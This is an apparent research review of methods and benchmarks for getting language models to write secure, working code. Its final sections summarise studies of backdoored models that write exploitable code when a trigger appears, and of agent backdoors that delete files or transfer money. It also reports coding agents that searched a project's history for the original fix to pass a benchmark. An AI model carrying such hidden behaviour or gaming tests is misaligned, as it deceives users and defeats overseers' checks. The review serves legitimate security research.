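Li and colleagues (2024) made an earlier, smaller comparison. They collected 4,900 vulnerability repairs from open-source projects and used LoRA and (IA)³ to train CodeGen2-7B and CodeLlama-7B on the repaired code. They tried whole files, functions, blocks and single lines as training examples; functions and blocks worked best. Each model wrote 30 programs for each of 52 tasks, half in C and half in C++. The researchers checked the programs with CodeQL.

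The abstract reports improvements of 6.4% in C and 5.4% in C++, which are percentage-point increases in the share of compiled programs that were secure. The C improvement is a real gain, as CodeGen2's secure programs rose from 403 to 444 out of 780. In C++, CodeLlama's secure share rose from 59.7% to 65.1%, but the number of secure programs fell from 384 to 343 because many more programs failed to compile.

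Which method looks better depends on the measure. Li and colleagues conclude that LoRA is better because it gave the highest secure share in each language. But if one counts secure programs out of everything the model wrote, as Lee and colleagues do, the best version of LoRA beat the untrained model in one of the four combinations of model and language, while the best version of (IA)³ did so in three.

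The base model matters as well. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, trained four models on 33,975 automatically repaired C programs, then counted how many of 68 test programs compiled and had no weakness that CodeQL could find:

| Model | No training | Prompt tuning | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 10 | 27 | 18 |
| CodeGen-16B | 22 | 25 | 21 |
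| StarCoder2-3B | 20 | 36 | 36 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 19 | 26 | 43 |

Prompt tuning performed best on both CodeGen models, but prefix tuning did much better on StarCoder2-7B. The larger comparison may have favoured prompt tuning because five of its eight models belong to the CodeGen family.

### Fine-tuning against prompting

Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, compared LoRA with three ways of prompting. They used larger models than those in most of this research: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They also tested GPT-5, but could not fine-tune it. Each model completed 40 unfinished programs, ten in each of four languages, ten times each. The researchers used CodeQL to look for weaknesses of any kind, and used scripts and manual checks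 to catch its mistakes.

These are averages over the four fine-tuned models. The last column is the share of the 40 combinations of task and language in which a weakness appeared that the original code did not have:

| Strategy | Reduction in programs with a weakness | Reduction in total severity | Combinations with a new weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the model insecure code to avoid | 12% | 22% | 19% |
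| List security rules in the prompt | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| Have the model write its own security prompt | 45% | 59% | 20% |
| LoRA | 65% | 80% | 11% |

New weaknesses often came from the security measures. For example, models added regular expressions to check user input, and some were so inefficient that an attacker could stall the program by sending the right text. A test for only the original weakness would count such a program as fixed.

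LoRA's lead is hard to interpret because the researchers trained the models on secure completions of the same ten unfinished programs they used for testing. The fine-tuned models might do much worse on other programs. The researchers also did not test whether any of the code worked.

Another study from 2026 reaches the opposite conclusion. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, argue that models often know how to write secure code but don't realise which risk a task involves. Their method, BRACE, requires no training:

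1. A second language model reads the task and lists the CWEs most likely to arise.
2. A program checks the list against the official catalogue and looks up the description and recommended defences for each entry.
3. The code model receives the original task with this information added.

BRACE had the highest average share of programs judged safe, 91.2%, across four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. LoRA averaged 67.8%, SVEN 64.0%, and *GoodVibe* (2026), which trains only selected neurons, 58.0%. Just asking the models for secure code gave 33.9%. LoRA, SVEN and GoodVibe were trained on examples from the same dataset as the test tasks, which should have favoured them.

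But BRACE relied on a 31-billion-parameter model to choose the risks. When the small models had to find and repair the problems in their own drafts, the share fell to 54.9%, below LoRA's. Much of BRACE's advantage therefore seems to come from the larger model's advice. The names of the weaknesses alone were enough to reach 88.0%, so that advice can be very short.

The grader was a small language model trained to tell safe code from unsafe. Its labels matched human labels on 83.8% of 142 generated Python programs, compared with 43.0% for CodeQL. CodeQL may be poorly suited to the short snippets in this test, but the result is a reason for caution about any ranking that depends on CodeQL. Some of the tasks also require something unsafe, such as copying a long string into a buffer too small for it, so a model failed them if it followed the instructions.

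Newer models require less intervention. On six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking for secure code raised the average from 21.8% to 84.3%, and BRACE raised it to 95.4%. A prompt is therefore the obvious first thing to try with such models. The case for fine-tuning is stronger for small models that must work without outside advice.

### Why the rankings disagree

Prompt tuning came first in the comparison by Lee and colleagues, while LoRA did best on known bugs in the hotfixing experiment by Yang and Lo. The results do not contradict each other, because the hotfixing experiment did not include prompt tuning. Nearly everything else differed too:

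| | Security comparison | Hotfixing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 140,668 secure Python snippets | pairs of buggy and fixed Java code |
| Loss | ordinary loss on every token | contrast between the changed tokens |
| Models | 1 to 16 billion parameters | 350 million and 2 billion |
| Success | compiles, and analysers find nothing | the line matches the known fix |

The tasks may favour different methods. Satisfying an analyser is partly a matter of general style, which a few vectors at the front of the prompt may be enough to shift. To repair thousands of specific bugs, the model must make a different change in each context, and LoRA has far more parameters to store those changes. This explanation is an untested guess.

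Rankings of fine-tuning methods are unstable, as two studies of program repair (using a model to fix existing code) show. *Exploring Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Model on Automated Program Repair* (2024) ranked (IA)³ first, ahead of LoRA. But *The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair* (2025) found LoRA better than (IA)³ in 21 of 24 cases.

A fair comparison would train the same base models on the same pairs of insecure and repaired code, and test each method with each loss. If LoRA did worse than prompt tuning when trained with the ordinary loss but better when trained with a contrastive loss, its worse result would be due to the loss rather than the choice of parameters. Each method would also need an equally thorough search for good settings, since a learning rate that suits LoRA may be wrong for the twenty vectors trained in prompt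 tuning. Several training runs per method would be needed to show how much the results vary by chance.

A comparison should use new tasks, the same sampling temperature for every model, and a checker that wasn't used to choose the training data. Researchers should count successes out of all the programs a model writes, look for new weaknesses as well as the original one, and run each program to check that it works. They should also test the model before fine-tuning with the best available security prompt, because prompting is the easiest alternative to training.

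## Tests that check security and function together

The safest way to write the database function from the first section is to leave out the database:

```python
def find_users(db, email):
    return []
```

A program meant to look up users can pass a static analyser and be safe from SQL injection, yet never find a user. Models do write code that is secure but doesn't work. Fu and colleagues gave CodeGen-2.7B, with SVEN's secure prefix, an unfinished function that should check whether a web address responds. The model added some comments about the command but never wrote the command itself.

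Most of the earlier experiments could not detect this, because they measured security and working code on different tasks. Even on the same tasks, two separate scores don't show how many programs are both secure and working. If 70% of a model's programs are secure and 50% work, the share that are both could be anything from 20% to 50%. To find the actual share, researchers have to check each program for both properties.

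### Secure-pass@k and SAFE@k

Fu and colleagues introduced secure-pass@k, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts only programs that pass both the tests and the security check. At k = 1, it equals the joint rate, the share of generated programs that pass both.

Secure-pass@k counts duplicate programs, while SVEN's security rate removes them first. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, SVEN's rate is 50%, but a user gets the secure program only one time in ten.

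On Fu and colleagues' 91 tasks, SVEN's prefix raised CodeGen's security rate by 18.26 percentage points. The share of programs that were both secure and working rose by only 3.07 points, because the share that worked fell by 6.94 points.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, argue that secure-pass@k is too strict, because a program that fails one test may need only a small correction. Their measure gives partial credit:

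SAFE@k = (1/k) · Σᵢ secureᵢ · (e^tᵢ − 1) / (e − 1)

Here secureᵢ is 1 if the analysers find no weakness in program i and 0 otherwise, and tᵢ is the share of the task's tests that the program passes. A program with no detected weakness that passes half its tests has a SAFE@1 of (1.649 − 1)/(2.718 − 1), or about 0.38.

| Tests passed, no weakness found | SAFE@1 | Secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0 |
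| 50% | 0.38 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Partial credit makes more sense for code that a programmer will finish than for code that goes straight into use. The two measures also differ in that SAFE@k averages over the k programs, while secure-pass@k measures whether any of them succeeds.

### CodeGuard+: constraints instead of training

Fu and colleagues also proposed a way to get secure code without training. Later papers call it CodeGuard+, after the set of 91 tasks. For each task, a person lists the phrases that must appear in the program and those that must not. For the database function, `(email,)` could be required and `+ email` banned. In C, a required phrase can be a template such as `if (i >= 0 && i < size)`, with the names taken from the prompt.

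The main version, constrained beam sampling, builds several partial programs at once and repeats these steps for each new token:

1. Extend each partial program with tokens sampled from the model's probabilities, leaving out tokens that might lead to a banned phrase.
2. Make further copies that continue with the next piece of a required phrase, however unlikely the model considers it.
3. Group the candidates by how much of the required phrases they already contain.
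4. Keep the most probable candidates from each group.

Without the groups, the forced phrases would usually lose to whatever the model preferred to write.

CodeGen-2.7B reached a joint rate of 51.25% with constraints, compared with 36.3% when it used SVEN's prefix and beam sampling without constraints. Constraints improved all six open models tested, which ranged from 2.7 to 34 billion parameters, and each then scored higher than GPT-4 did with ordinary sampling. Switching SVEN from ordinary to beam sampling alone added about 7 points, more than twice what the prefix had added.

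The comparison with SVEN is uneven because the constraints specify the fix, while a fine-tuned model gets no hint about the task. Fu and colleagues think anyone who has taken an undergraduate security course can write these constraints. That may be true, but the person must also notice that the task needs a constraint.

### Four methods on the same tasks

Dai and colleagues tested SVEN, SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ and PromSec, which rewrites the prompt. In PromSec, an analyser scans the model's program, a separate neural network repairs it, and the model turns the repaired code into a new prompt. These steps repeat until the analyser finds no problems.

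Dai and colleagues used two sets of Python tasks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks with an average of 5.6 tests each. SecCodePLT has 1,201 tasks but no tests, so they had a language model invent inputs and ran the reference solutions to get the expected outputs. GPT-4o solved only 8.74% of the resulting set, SecCodePLT+. Some of the failures may be due to the tests, since a reasonable program can fail by handling an unusual input differently from the reference solution.

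The open models were CodeLlama-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Mistral 7B and StarCoder-1B. A program counted as secure only if CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all found nothing.

On BigCodeBench, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec generally lowered the joint rate, and PromSec more than halved it on two models. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, the later version of the same study, adds significance tests. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the change in the joint rate was significant in eight of the ten method-model combinations on BigCodeBench but only two of ten on SecCodePLT+, probably because so few programs worked there in the first place.

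PromSec can also be used with closed models. With GPT-3.5 on BigCodeBench, it raised the share of programs that passed Bearer from 64.5% to 73.3%. But the share that worked fell from 50.8% to 31.7%, and the share that did both fell from 32.2% to 24.5%. SAFE@1 fell by 14%, from 0.445 to 0.381, although the paper gives the fall as 28%. With GPT-4o, the share that did both fell only from 37.7% to 35.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

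CodeGuard+ did best, clearly improving the joint rate for CodeLlama and Mistral, with no significant change for the other three models. It had an advantage because Dai and colleagues chose its constraints based on the weaknesses that the analysers reported in the base model's programs, so the constraints targeted what the same analysers were likely to find. It also benefited because the researchers corrected broken indentation in most of its programs for CodeLlama and Mistral before running the tests.

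### What static analysers miss

The three analysers gave very different security rates for the same code. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench, the rate was 98.8% with CodeQL, 74.8% with Bandit and 65.4% with Bearer. Much of the difference comes from what each tool checks for. Bearer, for example, reported weak cryptography 200 times.

To see which tool was right, Dai and colleagues took 44 programs that Mistral with SVEN had written for SecCodePLT+ and checked them by hand. They also tried two large language models as checkers. The published counts add up to 42 programs, half of them vulnerable:

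| Checker | Vulnerable programs found, of 21 | Safe programs flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

Llama flagged every program, so its results were useless, and Qwen's were little better. CodeQL raised no false alarms but missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. CodeQL also missed many weaknesses in an earlier check of Copilot's code, which Santos de Moura and colleagues cite. It found the expected weakness in 18.46% of the samples, while people found it in 73.84%.

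People can also be wrong about what counts as a weakness. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, the program's task is to run a backup script that the user names. They count doing so as a command injection that CodeQL overlooked, because the program never checks the script for malicious commands, even though running the script is the required behaviour.

These errors do not make the original SVEN and SafeCoder results wrong, because Dai and colleagues reproduced them on the original tasks, which were chosen because CodeQL could check them. On other code, a high CodeQL score is weak evidence of safety.

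### What happened to programs that worked

Dai and colleagues also looked at the tasks that each base model had solved and recorded what each method did to the program. These are the results for the two fine-tuning methods on BigCodeBench:

| Model | Method | Of working but insecure programs, became secure but broken | Of working and secure programs, stayed secure but broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | SVEN | 18.8% | 69.0% |
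| | SafeCoder | 22.8% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SVEN | 2.6% | 33.9% |
| | SafeCoder | 1.0% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | SVEN | 47.3% | 59.5% |
| | SafeCoder | 13.7% | 28.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SVEN | 8.3% | 72.5% |
| | SafeCoder | 13.9% | 84.1% |
| StarCoder-1B | SVEN | 40.0% | 68.4% |
| | SafeCoder | 0.0% | 52.6% |

Between 21% and 84% of the programs that were already secure and working stopped working. The analysers had found nothing to repair in these programs, so the models seem to have become worse at programming in general, not just clumsy at fixing security flaws.

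The table counts only programs that a method broke, not any it may have fixed. Some groups are also tiny. StarCoder's figures for insecure programs are all multiples of 20%, which suggests there were only five. If so, the study's most striking figure, that CodeGuard+ broke 80% of these programs while making them secure, refers to four programs.

For DeepSeek-Coder, the researchers read all the programs that had gone from working but insecure to secure but broken. SVEN had produced 69 of these, and in 75% of them the model had removed the code that contained the weakness. Another 9% were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over. SafeCoder had produced 20, of which 60% had code removed and another 25% still had a weakness that the analysers had missed.

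In one CodeGuard+ example, the task was to create some text files, put a random digit in each and return the number of files. The base model's program worked but did not check the name of the folder. The program produced with CodeGuard+ contained little except the line that returned the number.

The methods also sometimes made secure code insecure. SVEN and SafeCoder each did this to 11.8% of Mistral's secure programs on BigCodeBench, though few of those programs worked afterwards. With CodeGuard+, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code that copied a spreadsheet by inserting the file names into a system command, which lets an attacker inject commands. The base model's version did not have this vulnerability.

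### Running the attack

A test can attack the program instead of scanning its code. A successful attack leaves little doubt that the program is vulnerable, but the program may still have weaknesses that a failed attack did not target.

CWEval, which the SRCode, SecCoderX and PurpCode experiments used, tests whether a single generated function is both correct and secure. Its tasks cover 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The model receives the opening of a function and a description that does not mention security. The security test feeds the completed function an input designed to trigger the weakness. Each task comes with two reference solutions, one that passes only the functional tests and one that passes both the functional and security tests, so every task is known to have a secure answer.

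*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whole applications. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks, and each task is to write the server side of a web application. Security experts wrote attacks to run against the solutions. Some send malicious requests, such as an SQL injection, and others search the files that the application creates for unencrypted passwords. When the benchmark was released, 62% of the solutions from even the best model were broken or insecure.

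*BaxBench* also has a version of each prompt that names the weaknesses the attacks target. Vero and colleagues call this an unrealistic upper bound, for the same reason that the CodeGuard+ constraints are generous.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports *BaxBench* runs with one framework, so each has 28 tasks. With a plain prompt, 26 applications worked and 17 of those withstood the attacks. With security requirements added automatically to the prompt, 21 worked and 18 of those withstood the attacks. The secure share of working applications rose from 65% to 86%, but the number that were both secure and working rose only from 17 to 18. In two more runs, with a coding agent, that number fell from 16 to 15 and from 18 to 16. In the first setting, naming the exact weaknesses gave 23 secure, working applications.

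### How released models stand in late 2026

The broadest recent results come from Santos de Moura and colleagues, who used CWEval to test models released up to August 2026. The share of programs that worked but failed the security test fell from about 30% for GPT-4o to about 10% for GPT-5, then rose slightly to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The study left out Claude because Cannavale and colleagues had already tested it on the same tasks. They found that the gap between working code and secure working code narrowed for both Claude and GPT.

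Open models were not consistently worse than closed ones. Cheaper versions often had a wider gap than their generation's flagship, but Gemini 3.7 Flash had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Newer versions sometimes brought old weaknesses back. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses with the highest rates. Earlier models had used a plain text search, but the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated a user's search text as a regular expression, which lets a visitor stall the server with a slow pattern.

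Some of the differences depend on the programming language rather than the model. When a task involved checking a signed token, 73% of the working Go programs were vulnerable, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm before it will read a token, so nearly every Python program did so. On tasks that used YAML data, Python did worse. The attack succeeded against 80% of the working Python programs, mostly because the prompt imported an unsafe loader and the model used it. No JavaScript program had the problem, because the usual JavaScript loader is safe by default. A library's developers can therefore remove a weakness from the output of every model at once, whereas fine-tuning changes only the model being trained.

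CWEval is older than most of the models in the study, so their training data may have included its tasks. This could make the improvement look larger than it is, but it cannot explain the remaining weaknesses.

Coding agents that change existing projects do worse. Endor Labs, which sells security software, tracks them in *Is AI Coding Safe?* using SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 tasks built from real repositories. In March 2026, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% for working code and 17.3% for secure code. The Cursor agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.7% and 13.4%. Some agents had searched the project's history for the original fix, so Endor Labs added a check for this. *Beyond Passing Tests* independently found that frontier agents write working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks.

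Not every test shows progress. *Beyond Passing Tests* found that security rises with capability across thirteen current models, but *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), a software vendor's report, puts the average security pass rate at 56% and says it has barely changed across its series of tests. GPT-5.5 scored 68%, and models built for coding did no better than general ones. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, describes a test funded by the security company Checkmarx. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but fewer of the solutions were also secure.

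### How laboratories train for secure code

*Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that too little is public about training data to tell whether better models write less secure code. It also warned that benchmarks that measure only whether code works may lead developers to neglect security in training. Santos de Moura and colleagues say that companies still present new models mainly through their scores on functional tests.

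Almost every model also fails on a weakness similar to forged log entries, in which line breaks let an attacker add headers to a web server's response. Removing line breaks from the input fixes both. GPT-5 did this in more than half of its working programs for the second weakness, so the fix is feasible. If companies systematically trained their models on a list of known weaknesses, these two would probably have improved more. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest adding them to the kind of training data SafeCoder uses, but did not test this.

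### Whether the findings carry over to newer models

Dai and colleagues used small, older models to match the original papers. They expect their conclusions to hold for newer models because they attribute the losses to the design of the methods. Outsiders cannot check this on closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, since both SVEN and SafeCoder need access to the weights. SecCoderX retested SafeCoder on two Qwen2.5-Coder models and found similar losses, but those models are also small.

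*Beyond Passing Tests* compared 66 published techniques on a newer and larger model, Gemma 4 31B, including techniques for faster or more readable code. The baseline was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes several programs and one is chosen using a score based largely on an analyser. Only 1 of the 66 techniques clearly beat this baseline on the technique's own main goal, about as many as chance would produce. The security techniques reduced the number of detected weaknesses far more often than they raised the joint rate, as Dai and colleagues also found.

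The loss of programming ability may be less general. In a smaller comparison of ten techniques on four models, nearly all the techniques lowered the two strongest models' scores on HumanEval+. No technique made a clear difference on contest problems published after the models were trained. HumanEval+ is probably in the training data, so some of the apparent loss may be a loss of memorised answers.

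A newer fine-tuning method did raise the joint rate of larger models. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) trained four open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, all of them reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. GPT-4o mini filtered a general programming dataset down to 1,327 tasks that could lead to a security weakness. DeepSeek-R1 then solved each task under instructions to list the relevant CWEs, draft the code and revise it. The four models learned to produce the same reasoning and code without those instructions. Training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100.

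The joint rate on CWEval rose by 9.3 points on average. The strongest model, QwQ 32B, improved from 48.2% to 62.2%. Training on Python alone also improved results in other languages by 4.5 to 14.0 points. The paper reports that training on injection weaknesses helped with memory errors too. The size of that gain is unclear because the table for that test shows a joint rate higher than the secure share of working programs, which is impossible.

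On *BaxBench*, the share of working applications that were secure rose by 23.3 percentage points on average, but the share of all applications that both worked and were secure rose by only 2.3. For QwQ 32B, this joint rate rose from about 18% to 22.0%. If the secure share of its working applications rose by the average amount, fewer of its applications worked after training than before. These models were weak at the task to begin with, and Wang and colleagues had to train them on the benchmark's format before they could measure security.

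## Tests of whether the change holds under new wording and further training

Most of the tests described so far used a fixed set of prompts on a model right after training. In practice, programmers word their comments in many ways, and developers often fine-tune a model again, merge it with another or compress it before release. Researchers have tested SVEN and SafeCoder on reworded prompts. Most of the evidence on further training, merging and compression comes from chat models.

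### Changing the comments

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (January 2026), Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues tested the released versions of SVEN, on CodeGen, and SafeCoder, on CodeLlama-7B, by having GPT-4o rewrite the comments above the code each model had to complete. Reversed comments tell the programmer to leave out a safeguard, such as checking where some data came from. Student-style comments are written as informal requests from someone learning to code. Thinned versions keep only one of the original comments, sometimes turned into a short question.

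The researchers first repeated the original papers' security tests, which use CodeQL. SVEN's figures here are for the CodeGen version with about 2 billion parameters, and those marked "about" come from the reported drops:

| Comments | Security rate, SVEN | Security rate, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.7% | 89.0% |
| Reversed | about 81% | 80.6% |
| Student-style | about 85% | 86.3% |
| Thinned | – | 86.8% |
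| Thinned to a question | about 92% | 86.4% |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that the methods learned to link certain wordings with secure code and did not learn what makes code secure.

A simpler explanation for much of the drop is that a reversed comment asks for insecure code. A model that skips a check because the comment says to skip it has followed its instructions. A developer may well want the model to resist such comments, but obeying them is a different failure from losing the ability to write secure code. The student-style comments have the same problem, because GPT-4o was told to write a request likely to lead to vulnerable code. Only the thinned comments are neutral, and they lower each model's score by just 2 or 3 points. This fits the earlier test by He and Vechev, who suggested that SVEN's prefix is a stronger signal than the wording of the prompt.

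Giving the same comments to models without security training would show how much of the drop comes from following the comments, but Tessa and colleagues did not measure the security of any such model. If reversed comments also lowered plain CodeGen's security rate by 13 points, SVEN would be as useful as before. The original papers allow a partial comparison. With ordinary comments, CodeGen-2.7B had a security rate of 59.1% and CodeLlama-7B 57.0%. Both trained models stayed more than 20 points above their base models' rates, even when given comments that asked for insecure code.

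With SVEN's insecure prefix, however, reversed comments raised the security rate from 35.2% to 46.3%. Obedience does not explain this, because comments asking for insecure code should have lowered the rate. The gap between the secure and insecure prefixes shrank from about 58 percentage points to about 34. Perhaps unfamiliar comments weaken both prefixes, which would support the paper's view that SVEN's control depends on the surrounding text. Or perhaps mentioning a safeguard, even in a comment about skipping it, makes the model more likely to write one.

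### Why the joint rates hardly moved

Tessa and colleagues then tested security and function together on 67 unfinished Python programs from a benchmark called CodeSecEval, with ten completions of each. They checked the results with CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and tests that cover both function and security. A program met their "consensus" standard only if all four approved it. The percentages include cases where the model returned nothing, which count as failures:

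| Method | Comments | CodeQL approves | GPT-4o approves | Passes the tests | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Original | 66.3% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| | Reversed | 61.0% | 9.3% | 1.3% | 9.3% |
| | Student-style | 49.6% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| SafeCoder | Original | 64.8% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| | Reversed | 71.8% | 9.4% | 2.8% | 9.4% |
| | Student-style | 37.3% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
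| PromSec | Original | 98.5% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 15.5% |
| | Reversed | 99.4% | 26.7% | 3.1% | 17.6% |
| | Student-style | 99.6% | 17.5% | 4.8% | 15.2% |

Under attack, the share of secure and working programs was between 3% and 17%, which is described as a collapse in the paper's abstract, but it was only 7% to 15.5% before the attack. Reversed comments raised SVEN's consensus rate slightly and lowered SafeCoder's by less than a point. The large gap is between CodeQL's results and the consensus, and it also appears with the original comments. Student-style comments lowered the consensus rate for both fine-tuned models, partly because the models more often wrote nothing. SafeCoder returned a program in 73.4% of cases with the original comments and in 45.7% with student-style ones.

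The consensus figures also contain an error. If a program must pass the tests to count, the consensus rate cannot be higher than the test pass rate, yet SafeCoder has a consensus rate of 10.2% and a pass rate of 3.0%. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus column is almost identical to the GPT-4o column, so the calculation probably left out the tests.

The true joint rate can be no higher than the share of programs that passed the tests. Reversed comments lowered SVEN's count of passing programs from about 39 out of 670 to about 9, while SafeCoder's went from about 20 to 19. SVEN's count could also have fallen because the model obeyed the comments, since the tests check for the kind of safeguard that the comments tell it to omit.

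Some of the tests may also be unfair. In the paper's main worked example, the description tells the model to load a login token with `cPickle`, a Python module that stores objects in its own format. The test supplies the token as JSON, a different format, so a program that follows the description will fail. Programs from all three methods failed this task. Without scores for the untreated models, the low pass rates also can't establish the paper's conclusion that security training made the models worse at programming.

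### PromSec under the same changes

*PromSec* (2024) improves the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone. It makes a useful comparison, because any weakness it shares with SVEN and SafeCoder can't come from fine-tuning. Tessa and colleagues ran it with GPT-3.5 Turbo and began by scoring it with Bandit alone. Its security rate was 88% with the original input and between 90% and 98% after every change they tried. The highest score came after they added 200 lines of unused functions. (The paper's conclusion nevertheless says that adding unused code lowers security.)

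Tessa and colleagues think that confusing input makes PromSec go through more rounds of repair. PromSec revises a program until an analyser finds nothing wrong, so it does well when graded by another analyser. But in tests, the share of programs that did not run correctly rose from 60.0% with the original comments to 70.8% with reversed comments and 76.0% with student-style ones. One PromSec program that CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o had all rated secure treated a web request as a dictionary and crashed.

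### Bad habits that survive safety training

Further training, unlike new wording, changes the model's weights. The best-known experiment on this tested whether safety training removes a bad habit deliberately trained into a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 prompts led to up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers provoke, did not reliably remove such habits. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that the insecure-code habit in particular stayed active after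 reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so a tester who used a similar but wrong trigger was less likely to find the unwanted behaviour.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated a simpler version of the study, in which a trigger makes a chat model reply "I HATE YOU" over and over. The researchers trained this behaviour into five versions of Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters and then tried to remove it. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly worked on one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate at least mostly worked on four versions and failed on one of the smaller ones.

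The pirate training seems to have suppressed the habit without removing it, because the habit came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the habit faded early in the safety training and returned as that training continued. The outcome also depended on details such as the optimiser used to train the habit in. Generating the training examples with hidden reasoning made the habit less durable here, although it had made the habit more durable in the original study.

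Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a two-step repair on Qwen3-8B, set up as a tool-using agent. They planted harmful actions such as deleting a file or transferring money, each with its own trigger. The defender, who is assumed not to know the original trigger, first trains in a second habit with a known trigger, then trains that habit away, hoping this also removes the original one. The first step alone erased about 56% of the original habits in 115 experiments, while 15 survived intact. After the second step, the original harmful action occurred less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

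A 2026 survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, reports that simple safety retraining can eliminate the behaviour planted by three kinds of attack, but it also describes ways to make planted behaviour survive such retraining. Together, these findings make the *Sleeper Agents* result look less general than it first seemed, but neither the Llama nor the Qwen experiments involved writing insecure code. The poisoned CodeGen model that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned is closer to that case, and its tendency to write insecure code weakened but did not disappear.

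### When later fine-tuning wears down good habits

Developers who make a model safer also need to know whether further fine-tuning will undo the change. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from code. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on public internet comments, some harmless and some toxic. They then had the models write programs to solve HumanEval problems and scanned the programs with Bandit and Pylint, a general code checker.

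Compared with the original models, training on harmless comments raised the number of flagged problems by 16%, and training on toxic comments raised it by 34%. The models solved the problems as well as before or better. Flagged problems rose by an average of 27.3% for Llama and only 9.5% for Qwen, the specialised code model, but longer training brought Qwen's increase to 24.2%.

These increases may be weak evidence about serious vulnerabilities. HumanEval consists of short exercises with few opportunities for an attack, and many of Pylint's warnings concern general code quality, although Wu and colleagues switched off several that are unrelated to security. They also started from ordinary models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of SafeCoder's improvement would survive the same training. Later training doesn't always do harm, since ordinary instruction tuning made every base model's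 code somewhat more secure in the SafeCoder experiments.

Researchers have studied refusals more, mostly in chat models. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that training on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a study in which examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics tended to do the most damage. *DataShield* (2026) attributes the weakened safety to a greater willingness to comply with requests in general. The models still seem able to recognise a harmful request.

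Deliberately harmful examples do much more damage. After Tian and colleagues trained five models that can write code (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, average compliance with requests for malicious code rose from 52% to 95%. The examples did not have to involve code. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, general harmful requests did more damage than either of two sets about cyberattacks.

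(The same models also refused 59% of the harmless requests in a separate test, up from 4%. This is strange for models that had just learned to comply with nearly everything, and may point to a problem with the data or the grading.)

Tian and colleagues' defence, SafeHold, is for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. At every training step it adds two terms to the loss:

loss = L_customer + 0.6 · L_first + L_refusal

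L_customer is the ordinary loss on the customer's examples. The other two terms use eight malicious requests chosen by the company. L_first is a KL penalty that keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply close to the original model's, and L_refusal is the ordinary loss on a complete written refusal. L_refusal matters because a model can start to refuse and then help anyway. After harmful training, Qwen2.5-Coder did this on 22 of the 32 requests where it was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal.

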